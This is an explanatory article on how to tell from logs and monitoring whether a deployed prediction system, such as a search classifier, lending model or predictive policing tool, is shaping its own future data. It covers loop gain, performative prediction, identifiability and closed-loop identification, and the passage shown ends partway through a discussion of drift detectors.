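# Identifying feedback loops in deployed AI systems from observational data

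## What is a feedback loop in a deployed AI system?

A feedback loop in a deployed AI system is a chain of causes in which the system's output changes something in the world and that change alters the system's later output. A deployed system works on live cases, so people act on what it produces. Loops can arise wherever a model influences the records it later reads or learns from, for example in recommender systems, credit scoring, predictive policing and medical risk scores. An organisation that runs such a system usually has plenty of records of the system's past behaviour, but it needs causal reasoning to judge whether those records show a loop, and how strong it is.

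*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a simple feedback loop in a search engine. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) estimates whether a search result is "newsy", meaning relevant to people who want to read the news. It has learned from historical data that newsy results attract many clicks, so it gives higher scores to results with a high click-through rate, the share of viewers who click. The search engine then features the high-scoring results, which raises their click-through rates, so the classifier scores them even higher the next time it runs. Wager and colleagues call the example caricatured, since it illustrates the concern and does not report an observed case.

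This loop can run without retraining the classifier, because the clicks come back as an input to its rule. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, uses a narrower definition, in which a loop arises when predictions change the input for future training. That definition would exclude the search example, even though its score still rises.

### Two causal claims

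The search engine has a loop only if the score affects clicks, by way of the featured position, and clicks affect the later score. These are two separate causal claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence of a loop. Suppose engineers feature some randomly chosen results for a week and clicks on them rise by a fifth. This shows that position affects clicks, but if the classifier reads only the text of the page, the extra clicks don't change the later score. Or suppose an engineer can see in the code that clicks raise the score. There is still no loop if nobody looks at the featured box, because the score then doesn't affect clicks.

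Two real effects form a loop only if one changes the data that the other depends on. The clicks that promotion adds must be among those the classifier counts. If the log discarded clicks on featured results, the added clicks would not reach the classifier.

A one-way effect is easy to mistake for a feedback loop, as a medical example from Fybish and Susnjak shows. A hospital uses a model to estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. This is outcome performativity, where a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. It is a type of performative prediction, where a prediction changes the distribution of the data it is about. So far, the effect runs only from the model's output to the world. It becomes a feedback loop if the hospital adds the death to the training data and the next version of the model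 rates similar patients as more likely to die.

### The loop unrolled in time

Drawn on paper, the search example is a circle:

score → featured position → clicks → score

This is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, and it contains a cycle: a reader who follows the arrows from the score arrives back at the score. That is awkward, because many methods of causal inference assume a graph without cycles, a directed acyclic graph or DAG. Putting dates on the variables removes the difficulty:

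score on Monday → featured position on Monday → clicks on Monday → score on Tuesday → featured position on Tuesday → …

The mechanism is the same, but Monday's score and Tuesday's score are now separate variables. Monday's clicks affect Tuesday's score, but nothing on Tuesday can affect Monday, so the chain of causes never forms a circle, even over years. Instead, the same steps repeat every day. The system's output affects behaviour, the behaviour produces data, and the data affects the next day's output.

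Splitting variables by time removes a cycle only if the records are fine-grained enough. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) gives the example of caffeine and sleep. When each variable combines measurements from several points in time, each can be a cause of the other, and the graph has a cycle. Splitting one of them into an earlier and a later part gives a DAG but requires more frequent measurements. If variables interact very fast, as stock prices do, there may be no meaningful way to split them. The search engine could have the same problem. If the classifier rescores results every hour but the log keeps only daily averages, both effects occur within a single row of the log, and the graph has a cycle again. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) makes the general point that causation cannot run backwards in time, so assuming there are no cycles restricts only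 the arrows within one time step.

### Five types of loop

In the search loop, the decision affects a measured input, but decisions can also affect other parts of a system. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by what the decision affects. It describes automated decision-making as a pipeline. A person comes before the system, the system measures some of the person's characteristics (the features), a model trained on past cases predicts an outcome, a decision follows, and the real outcome is observed later. The decision can affect every stage except computing the prediction.

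| Loop | What the decision affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers. They stop using it, and new data come only from native speakers |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions, which changes what the reader clicks on later |
| Feature | The measured characteristics | A borrower repays a loan, and the credit score that lenders will see next time goes up |
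| Model | Which cases enter the training or validation data | A lender finds out about repayment only from the applicants who got a loan |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A lender charges a risky applicant more interest, the applicant defaults because of it, and the default goes into the training data |

Some of these types are narrower than their names suggest. The higher interest rate makes default more likely, but Pagan and colleagues count this as a loop only if the lender later uses the outcome. Similarly, retraining a model does not always create a model loop. If every case enters the training data regardless of the decision, the model's decisions play no part in how it changes over time.

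Individual and feature loops are hard to tell apart in practice. An applicant who studies for a college entrance test may have learned the subject or only how to do well on the test, and the higher mark looks the same in the records. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people respond strategically like this to improve their chances.

One system can contain several loops at once, and lending can have all five. Some loops leave better evidence than others. A sampling loop loses evidence as people leave the system. The speech recogniser's logs, for example, hold nothing from the people who gave up on it, and its average accuracy may even improve after they leave. Pagan and colleagues checked their list against 24 papers, mostly on fairness in automated decisions, and found that it covered the examples in them. They add that the list can easily be extended, for example by splitting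 one stage of the pipeline into several.

### Loop gain

How much a feedback loop matters depends on its loop gain, the product of the effects along the loop, which gives the share of a disturbance that returns after one pass. Suppose that in the search engine, one extra point of score raises the click-through rate by 0.2 percentage points, and each extra percentage point adds 2.5 points to the next score. The gain is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. If a glitch adds 10 points to a result's score on one day, 5 of them are left after one pass, then 2.5, then 1.25. With a gain of 1.1, the same 10 points become 11, 12.1 and 13.3, and keep growing. Because the gain is zero if either effect is zero, a loop needs both of its causal claims to be true.

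Wager and colleagues use the same quantity in their simplest model, where raising today's published prediction by δ raises tomorrow's by βδ. The slope β is the gain of one pass.

A feedback loop with a gain below 1 can still have a large effect, because although the effect of a brief glitch fades, the effect of a lasting change builds up. Suppose the gain is 0.5 and a page improves by enough to add 10 points to each day's score. The loop adds another 5 points, then 2.5, and so on, so the total increase approaches 20. For any gain between −1 and 1, the loop eventually multiplies the effect of a lasting change by 1/(1 − gain), which is 10 at a gain of 0.9. A system's scores can therefore look steady even when most of their value comes from its own past output.

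A reinforcing loop has a positive gain and pushes a disturbance further in the same direction. A balancing loop has a negative gain and pushes against the disturbance. With a gain of −0.5, the glitch of 10 becomes −5, then 2.5, then −1.25 on successive passes, and a lasting push of 10 settles at about 6.7. With a gain of −1.1, the swings grow with every pass.

The sign of the gain does not determine whether a system is stable. Pagan and colleagues make this point about balancing loops, but they also write that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems. That claim is too strong for a loop that runs in separate passes, because a linear system with a positive gain of 0.5 can produce the sequence 10, 5, 2.5, which shrinks towards zero. Their remark about non-linear systems is more useful in practice. A click-through rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so growth at a gain of 1.1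 must eventually slow, and a gain that engineers measure for obscure pages may not hold for popular ones.

### Loops that harm and loops that help

Many writers call feedback loops positive or negative, and some of them mean good or bad. Pagan and colleagues point to a paper that calls a loop "negative" because it increases reoffending, although that loop is positive in the engineering sense. The terms "reinforcing" and "balancing" avoid this confusion because neither implies that the result is good or bad.

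Predictive policing is the standard example of a reinforcing loop that does harm. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) used it as a case study in a 2022 report on bias in algorithms. Biased crime records lead to predictions that send police to one area. The police then detect crime mainly in that area, and the new records are used to make the next predictions.

Balancing loops can also do harm. Fybish and Susnjak describe a model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. A high score triggers follow-up care, which prevents the readmission, as intended. But if the hospital retrains the model on those records without noting who received the care, the next version will learn that such patients are rarely readmitted, and they may lose the follow-up that kept them well.

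Feedback loops can also correct errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups. In one version, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its recommendations produced new, accurate information about what those users liked, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. In another version, users who received no recommendation left, and new users tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. Because the modellers chose the rules in both versions, the simulations show that a loop can remove a bias, but not how often this happens in deployed systems.

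### The causal vocabulary

Observational data are records of a system running as usual, with nothing varied for the sake of study. The search engine's ordinary log of scores, positions and clicks is an example. Monday's and Tuesday's scores in this log will agree closely whether or not there is a loop. Wager and colleagues note that successive predictions are almost always strongly correlated, and that this correlation is not evidence that one affects the other. For example, an earthquake can keep a page popular for several days and raise its score each day. The earthquake is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other. Past values of the outcome can also be confounders. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* gives an example in which earlier sleep can influence both how much coffee someone drinks and how that person sleeps later.

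An intervention sets a variable from outside, instead of observing the value it happens to take. Looking up all the results that scored 80 tells an engineer what such results are like. Giving a result a score of 80, whatever the classifier computed, tells the engineer what the score does. Wager and colleagues define feedback through a comparison of this second kind:

feedback = tomorrow's prediction as it turned out − tomorrow's prediction had the model never published any

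Nobody can observe both terms for the same search result on the same day, so the difference has to be estimated rather than calculated directly from records.

One way to detect a feedback loop is to use an instrument, a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the variable under study. Wager and colleagues create one by adding a little random noise to the published scores. The noise is independent of outside events such as earthquakes, so if Tuesday's scores depend on Monday's noise, Monday's published scores must have affected Tuesday's through the loop. However, adding noise is an intervention, so the resulting records are no longer purely observational. Sometimes a natural experiment provides the variation instead. This is a change made for other reasons that varies the system almost as an experimenter would, such as a company's routine update of its house-price model.

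A quantity is identifiable if enough data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. If a system with a feedback loop and a system without one could both have produced the same log, the loop gain is not identifiable from that log, and collecting more records of the same kind will not help. An extra assumption may make the gain identifiable, but the estimate may then be wrong if the assumption is false.

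### Who needs the answer

The people who run a system need to know whether it has a feedback loop before they change it. Wager and colleagues studied a search engine's classifier that was about to be more closely integrated with other predictive systems there. There was concern that the new connections would create bad loops, and they wanted an early warning. Operators also need to know about loops before retraining. New data will bring a hospital's model up to date if the patients have simply grown older, but if the model itself has changed the records, retraining will fit it to its own effects.

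FRA recommends that anyone using algorithms to make or support decisions about people assess them before deployment and regularly afterwards, because bias can grow when algorithms are updated using their own outputs.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to address feedback loops in some "high-risk" systems, a category that includes tools for hiring and credit scoring. The rule, in the third part of paragraph 4 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that possibly biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any such loop.

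This is narrower than the general idea of a feedback loop. A frozen classifier whose inputs include clicks caused by its own outputs does not continue to learn, so that sentence would not cover it even in a high-risk use, though the same paragraph's general resilience requirement might. The article also prescribes no test for deciding whether a loop exists.

The rule does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the wording of Article 15 but postponed its application, partly because the technical standards were late. The rule will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, under Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028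 to those covered through product-safety law, under Annex I. The amendment also lets providers and deployers of other AI systems process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs, but it does not require anyone to look for bias.

A hiring tool that is already on the market when the rule starts to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. But a tool intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design does not change.

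## Why can ordinary logs fail to reveal a loop?

A log records what happened under the model in use at the time. Whether there is a feedback loop depends on what would have happened under a different model, or with no model, and the log does not record that. So an operator may have years of records in which predictions closely match outcomes and still not know whether the predictions helped cause the outcomes.

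### Performative prediction

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an authoritative economic forecast necessarily invalidates it, because people act on it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts this debate as background to a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues proposed for machine learning in 2020.

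Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo's framework replaces this with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The map doesn't depend on earlier deployments, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution both times. It also leaves out causes of change other than the model, such as a recession.

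Suppose a lender gives all its applicants the same predicted chance of default, p, and charges more interest when p is higher. If the lender predicted no risk at all, 20 per cent would default. Each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point, through the interest:

default rate = 0.2 + 0.5p

The lender starts at p = 0, sees 20 per cent default and retrains, so the new prediction is 20 per cent. The extra interest raises defaults to 30 per cent. The next prediction is therefore 30 per cent, followed by 35 and 37.5, and the sequence approaches 40. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same cycle in general terms: the operator optimises the model, then deployment shifts the distribution. As a formula, the model after round k is

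θ(k+1) = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ(k)))

where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss, or error score, of model θ on data from the distribution D.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this retraining converges to a single point if εβ/γ is below 1. ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, β limits how strongly the gradient of the loss reacts to a change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. In the lender's case, with squared error as the loss, ε is 0.5 and β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.5, the same as the loop gain.

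Retraining may never settle if the distribution map has jumps, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. For example, a hospital might arrange follow-up care whenever its predicted readmission rate reaches 30 per cent, and the care might lower the rate from 40 per cent to 20. After predicting 40, the hospital provides the care, observes 20 and predicts 20. It then stops the care, observes 40 and begins again. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) allows for any distribution map, even a discontinuous one, when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). It extends the idea of stability to mixtures, in which the operator chooses among several models with fixed probabilities.

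The hospital's swings would at least be visible in its records. The lender's system settles down, which makes its loop harder to recognise.

### Stable and optimal models

At 40 per cent the lender's predictions match the outcomes, and retraining changes nothing. The model is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

θ(stable) minimises Risk(θ, D(θ(stable)))

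At a second lender, interest rates have no effect on default, and 40 per cent of applicants default whatever rate they are charged. Its log also shows a predicted and an actual default rate of 40 per cent. The two logs are identical, although the first system has a loop gain of 0.5 and the second has no loop.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple check for stability: collect data under the current model, train the best model on them, and see whether it beats the current one. Both lenders would pass. The check is useful for deciding whether to retrain, but passing it is not evidence against feedback. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because data collected there never contradict the model. Testing the predictions in more detail may not help. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the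 data but whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

A stable model need not be the best one to deploy. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest loss on the data that follow its own deployment:

θ(optimal) minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

Unlike in the formula for stability, the distribution here changes with the candidate model. In the lending example, a prediction of 40 per cent has an average squared error of 0.24. A prediction of zero would lead to cheap loans, and only 20 per cent of borrowers would default. Outcomes would then be easier to predict, and the error would be only 0.20. But on the lender's existing records, where 40 per cent defaulted, the prediction of zero would have an error of 0.40, so the better model would look much worse.

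Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this kind of comparison to separate two ways of predicting well: learning, which means fitting current conditions, and steering, which means moving people towards conditions in which the loss is smaller. In the example, switching the prediction from 40 per cent to zero raises the loss by 0.16 on the current data, but the change in borrowers' behaviour lowers it by 0.20. The log at the stable point provides enough information to calculate the increase but not the reduction.

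The lender's earlier records were more informative. As its prediction rose from 0 to 20 to 30 per cent, defaults rose from 20 to 30 to 35 per cent, which is half a point for each point of prediction. If nothing else affected defaults in those years, that ratio is the gain. The prediction then changed less with each retraining, until there was no variation left to estimate the gain from. An operator who keeps only recent data may have discarded the records that showed the loop.

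### When the prediction is a fixed function of the features

The lender in this example gave everyone the same prediction. Most deployed models give different people different predictions, and it may seem that comparing those people would reveal the effect. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, examined when it does. They assume that predictions affect outcomes but leave the features alone, and that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own prediction. The quantity they want is

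M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome Y among people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention. An operator who knew M could work out how a new model would affect average outcomes before deploying it.

The difficulty appears in the simplest possible case. Let there be one feature, x, with a direct effect b on the outcome, and let the prediction have an effect a:

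outcome = b·x + a·prediction

If the model computes its prediction as t·x, then

outcome = (b + a·t)·x

The log therefore shows one slope, b + a·t. Suppose t is 1 and the slope is 1.3. Each row in this table agrees perfectly with that log:

| Possible world | b | a | Slope with t = 1 | Slope with t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction has no effect | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| The prediction has some effect | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
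| The prediction has all the effect | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

With a larger log, we could estimate the 1.3 more precisely, but we still could not tell how much of it comes from b and how much from a. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove more generally that if the prediction is a fixed function of the features and affects the outcome, data collected under that one model cannot identify M without further assumptions. In causal inference, this problem is called a lack of overlap. People with the same features always receive the same prediction, so we cannot compare their outcomes under different predictions.

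The problem is common in practice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that risk predictions are often fixed functions of the recorded features. It adds that a risk model rarely affects the outcome by itself, because it usually informs a person who makes the decision. That person's discretion may introduce variation, but they may also be responding to something the log omits, such as how ill a patient looks.

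Comparing people who received high predictions with people who received low ones doesn't show whether the predictions affected outcomes either. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) explains why, for an expert's predictions as well as a model's. A doctor gives a bad prognosis to the sicker patients, and more of them die, even if the prognosis doesn't change their care. The comparison shows only that the doctor's predictions separate patients with different outcomes. To find out whether predictions cause outcomes, Gower-Winter and Krempl assign the predictions at random.

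Changing the model can identify both a and b if b stays the same. If the operator deploys a model with t = 2 and the slope becomes 1.6, then a = (1.6 − 1.3)/(2 − 1) = 0.3, and b must be 1.0. But if a recession raised b from 1.3 to 1.6 in the meantime, both logs would look the same even if the prediction had no effect. Using a real update as a natural experiment depends on the same assumption about b.

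An effect of 0.3 on the outcome creates a loop only if the outcome also changes the model. If the operator retrains the model by setting the next t to the observed slope, the loop gain is a, or 0.3, and t settles at 1/(1 − 0.3), about 1.43. Engineers can usually check the retraining in their own code, but they have to infer the effect of predictions on people.

### Three ways to separate the effects

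Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which records from a single model are enough. The simplest is randomness in the predictions. If the system adds a little noise to each prediction, some people with the same features receive different predictions, and analysts can estimate *a* from the differences in their outcomes. Some operators add noise for reasons other than research, such as protecting privacy by making a published value reveal less about any individual.

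Randomness in predictions identifies only the effects of predictions that the old model could have given to the same kind of person. If the noise never moved a score by more than 5 points, the log can't show what a change of 30 points would do unless the analyst assumes the effect is linear. Many operators also have reasons to avoid random predictions. In lending, random predictions would mean random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point to the regulations that lenders must follow. Randomness elsewhere in the system can sometimes substitute for random predictions. Decisions based on the prediction may be partly random, or the features may be noisy measurements, as a school test score is of a student's ability. Using noisy features requires knowing how the measurement error behaves.

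It can also help if the model is overparameterised, which here means that the prediction depends on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome's direct dependence on them. Suppose the model computes x² + x, while the direct effect of x is a straight line. With b = 1.0 and a = 0.3, the outcome is

1.0·x + 0.3·(x² + x) = 1.3·x + 0.3·x²

Since the direct effect is linear, the 0.3·x² term must have come through the prediction. This gives a = 0.3, and subtraction then gives b, so finding them requires no randomness.

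The argument fails if the direct effect is itself curved. An outcome of 1.3·x + 0.3·x² with no effect of the prediction fits the same log. A large neural network therefore does not satisfy the condition merely by having many parameters. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think a mismatch in complexity is a reasonable assumption in practice, because features and predictions have no obvious reason to act on the outcome in similar ways. But operators train models to imitate the outcome, and retraining can remove the mismatch entirely. If a stable model fits the average outcome perfectly, then

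prediction = direct effect + a·prediction

so the prediction equals the direct effect divided by 1 − a. The two then have exactly the same shape, and the condition fails.

In the remaining case, the prediction takes only discrete values, such as "high risk" and "low risk". Suppose a lender labels applicants high-risk when their score reaches 60. Applicants at 59.9 and 60.1 are almost the same, but only those at 60.1 get the label. If 10 per cent default just below the line and 14 per cent just above it, the jump of 4 percentage points is an estimate of the label's effect on default. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

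Regression discontinuity works only if everything else changes smoothly at the cutoff. If the lender also demands a guarantor from a score of 60, the jump combines the effects of the label and the guarantor requirement. If applicants can adjust their answers to finish just below 60, the two groups are no longer alike. Even when neither problem arises, the jump measures the effect only for people near the cutoff. To extend it to an applicant scoring 20 or 95, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues must assume that the effects of the features and the label add up, with neither changing the other. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) gives more general conditions under which an effect is identifiable without overlap, and covers regression discontinuity as one application. Those conditions also restrict which distributions the analyst considers possible.

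Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their three conditions on a Census income dataset. They kept the real features but calculated the outcomes from their own formulas, so they knew the true effect of the predictions. They then trained a second model, a meta-model, to forecast the outcome from the features and the recorded prediction, and tested it on data generated under a very different predictor. With 200,000 training rows and any one of the conditions met, the meta-model did as well as a model trained directly on the new predictor's data. Small amounts of noise were enough. In the test of overparameterisation, a neural network with three hidden units generated the direct effect, and recording the prediction began to help once the deployed network was more complex than that one.

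These experiments confirm that the method works when its conditions hold. They can't show how often the conditions hold in a deployed system, because the researchers built them into the data. The causal model also excludes some common cases. One borrower's cheap loan may help a neighbour's business, so that the neighbour's outcome depends on someone else's prediction. Applicants may change their features in response to the predictive model. That model may also use features that are correlated with the outcome but don't cause it.

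### The cost of getting the split wrong

An operator might ignore the effect of predictions and simply forecast outcomes from features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate how much worse such a forecast becomes when the deployed model changes, assuming that the prediction has a linear effect of strength a:

c₁·a²·d² ≤ extra loss ≤ c₂·a²·d²

Here d² is the average squared difference between the old and new models' predictions, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the curvature of the loss function. For squared error both are 1, so the extra loss is exactly a²·d². In the slope example, a forecast learned under t = 1 is 1.3·x, while the outcome under t = 2 is 1.6·x. The error is 0.3·x, and its square, 0.09·x², matches the formula. The extra loss is zero only if predictions have no effect or the two models make the same predictions.

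Including the prediction as an input can make forecasts worse when its effect is not identifiable. The fitting program may return the bottom row of the table, with b = 0 and a = 1.3, because it matches the old log as well as any other row does. It would then forecast a slope of 2.6 under the new model, when the true slope is 1.6. Including the prediction would thus raise the squared error from 0.09·x² to 1.0·x². Mendler-Dünner and colleagues saw this failure in their experiment without noise, where the meta-model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction and did worse than a forecast that ignored it.

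They conclude that operators should change models gradually, because both the error and its variability grew in the experiments as the new model moved further from the old one. They also recommend recording the predictions that the system actually gave, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that benchmark datasets rarely include. Operators can recompute old predictions if the model was a fixed function of recorded features and someone kept that version, but they can't reconstruct added noise or a clerk's manual override.

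In some recent work, researchers assume a form for the distribution map and study how reliable the results are. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a central limit theorem for models that change their own data, which lets an analyst calculate confidence intervals and test hypotheses. These intervals account for the limited sample size but not for the ambiguity in the slope example, which would remain in an infinite sample.

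*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) considers a learner who knows the map's parameters only to within intervals. The bound on the learner's error includes a term proportional to the total width of those intervals, and more training data from the old distribution cannot remove that term. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) covers the case where the assumed form of the map is wrong. It tests confidence intervals for the "plug-in optimum", the model that would be best if the fitted map were true. An interval can be correct for that model even if another model would perform better in reality.

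### The same problem in control engineering

Engineers met this difficulty in factories decades earlier. They wanted to measure how a process responds to its controls, but for safety or production reasons they often could not switch off the regulator adjusting those controls. In the resulting records, the input depends on the output.

A heated room shows what goes wrong. Let y be the room's temperature in degrees above target and u the heating, measured from its usual level. Suppose that

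next y = 0.9·y + 0.5·u + random disturbance

and that the thermostat sets u = −0.8·y. Substituting gives next y = 0.5·y plus the disturbance. A room whose heater is broken, but which returns to the target faster by itself, could follow next y = 0.5·y + 0·u and produce the same log. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give the general form of this example and point out that knowing the thermostat's rule doesn't help. The analyst can write down −0.8 and still not separate 0.9 from 0.5, just as knowing t = 1 did not separate b from a.

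Some methods give a wrong answer rather than an ambiguous one. Suppose an analyst correlates heating with temperature in this log and ignores the order of events. The thermostat's rule is u = −0.8·y, so the analyst recovers its inverse, y = −1.25·u, and heating appears to cool the room. Gustavsson and colleagues report that several researchers, including the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, had warned of this error.

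Akaike proposed a way around this problem in *On the use of a linear model for the identification of feedback systems* (1968). The method uses ordinary least squares to predict each variable from the past values of the variables in the loop, then derives the responses from those predictions. According to Gustavsson and colleagues, Akaike was particularly concerned with systems in which an unmeasured disturbance enters the feedback path. In the room, that could be someone who occasionally turns the heater up for reasons unrelated to the temperature. The heating then varies independently of y, as a prediction does when the system adds noise to it.

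Gustavsson and colleagues' theorem shows how engineers can supply such variation deliberately. If they add a sufficiently varied outside signal to each input, they can identify the process whatever the regulator does. They can instead switch between regulators, and two suitably different ones are enough when the process has as many inputs as outputs. In the example, changing the thermostat to u = −0.4·y would give next y = 0.7·y in the room with the working heater and 0.5·y in the other. This change serves the same purpose as replacing the t = 1 model with a t = 2 model. The theorem requires the process itself to stay the same, which is more plausible for a boiler than for borrowers over several years.

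A single unchanging regulator can also be enough if it is complicated. If the thermostat responds to the temperature one step earlier, the log will show an effect of that earlier temperature. If the room itself has no such delay, the effect must have come through the heater. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identifiability with a fixed, linear, noise-free regulator and no outside signal. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, later showed that a sufficiently complex controller makes outside signals unnecessary even with several inputs and outputs, though adding such signals gives the same accuracy from a shorter record.

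This argument closely resembles the one from overparameterisation and has the same weakness, which is that the analyst has to know in advance how complicated the process is. Gustavsson and colleagues show that the analyst generally cannot work this out afterwards from the data, because a more complicated process may produce an identical log under the same regulator.

Feedback does not by itself make data poor. Gustavsson and colleagues compared experiments with the same limit on how much the output could vary, and found that those with feedback could be as accurate as those without. They suggest using the regulator to keep the output as steady as possible, then adding random variation up to that limit.

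### Records that depend on the decision

So far the log has contained every outcome, and the difficulty has been explaining them. In some systems, such as lending and predictive policing, the system's decisions also determine which outcomes get recorded.

Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, but one receives 60 per cent of the patrols because of old records, and the other 40 per cent. If the share of offences that officers discover equals the district's share of patrols, they record 60 offences in one district and 40 in the other. Based on these records, the police divide the next month's patrols 60 to 40 again. The loop gain is 1, so the original imbalance neither grows nor fades. The software's forecasts also look accurate, since it predicts 60 per cent of crime in the first district and 60 per cent of recorded crime occurs there.

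An analyst cannot correct this impression from the log alone, because recorded crime is the number of offences multiplied by the chance that officers record each one. A total of 60 could be 100 × 0.6 or 120 × 0.5. Two districts with 120 and 80 offences, and a 0.5 chance of recording in both, would give the same totals of 60 and 40.

Outside data can separate the two factors. Lum and Isaac, in *To predict and serve?* (2016), applied a published predictive policing algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared those records with estimates of drug use based on a national survey, which does not depend on where officers patrol. Estimated drug use was spread widely across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, and the algorithm would have sent officers back to them. This is strong evidence that the records gave a distorted picture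 of drug use. Because the deployment was simulated, the study does not measure how police would have responded to the predictions.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) analyses a mathematical model in which police choose which districts to patrol based on past discoveries of crime. In the model, the imbalance in patrols can grow until almost all of them go to one district, even though crime rates differ only slightly. Reports from residents weaken the effect in the model but do not remove it, because discoveries made on patrol still enter the data.

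Their remedy is to give a discovery less weight if the police were likely to be in that district anyway. In the two-district example, dividing 60 by 0.6 and 40 by 0.4 gives 100 offences in each. This works only if the police have recorded how they allocated patrols and if discoveries rise in proportion to patrols. Every district also needs some patrols, because a district that officers never visit has no discoveries to reweight.

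## What does monitoring over time show?

Operators usually monitor a deployed system by plotting its predictions, inputs and errors over weeks or months. A feedback loop can show up in these plots while it is still changing the data, as it did when the lender's default rate rose from 20 to 30 to 35 per cent. But these values also change for many other reasons, and systems without feedback can produce some of the same patterns.

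Suppose a model scores the same people every day. Their underlying risks differ with a standard deviation of 2, and each score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between today's and tomorrow's scores is then

2² / (2² + 0.5²) = 4 / 4.25 ≈ 0.94

There is no feedback here. The scores agree because the people are the same on both days.

A loop would barely change this correlation. If half of each day's deviation carried over into the next day's score and the overall spread stayed the same, the correlation would be 4.125/4.25, or about 0.97. An analyst with a long record can subtract each person's average to remove the lasting differences between people. The remaining deviations have a day-to-day correlation of about 0 without the loop and 0.5 with it. But an illness that fades by half each day would also produce a correlation of 0.5, even if nobody saw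 the scores.

### Drift detectors

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, whatever the cause. Many operators run drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when a stream of data changes. Some monitor the model's inputs and others its errors.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) can monitor an input. It keeps a window of recent values, divides it into an older and a newer part at many different points, and compares the averages of the two parts. If the averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it raises an alarm and discards the older part.

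The drift detection method (DDM) monitors the error rate. It stores the lowest rate so far and raises an alarm when the rate climbs about three standard deviations above it, so a falling error rate never triggers an alarm. If the lowest rate was 10 per cent after 900 cases, one standard deviation is 1 percentage point, and the alarm comes at about 13 per cent.

In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues tested both detectors on simulated feedback. Each case had one feature, between −1 and 1, and belonged to one of two classes. Whenever the classifier gave a case a particular label, similar cases became slightly more common, much as a successful loan application might encourage similar people to apply. The researchers varied the strength of this effect and ran each setting 50 times, with 100,000 cases per run.

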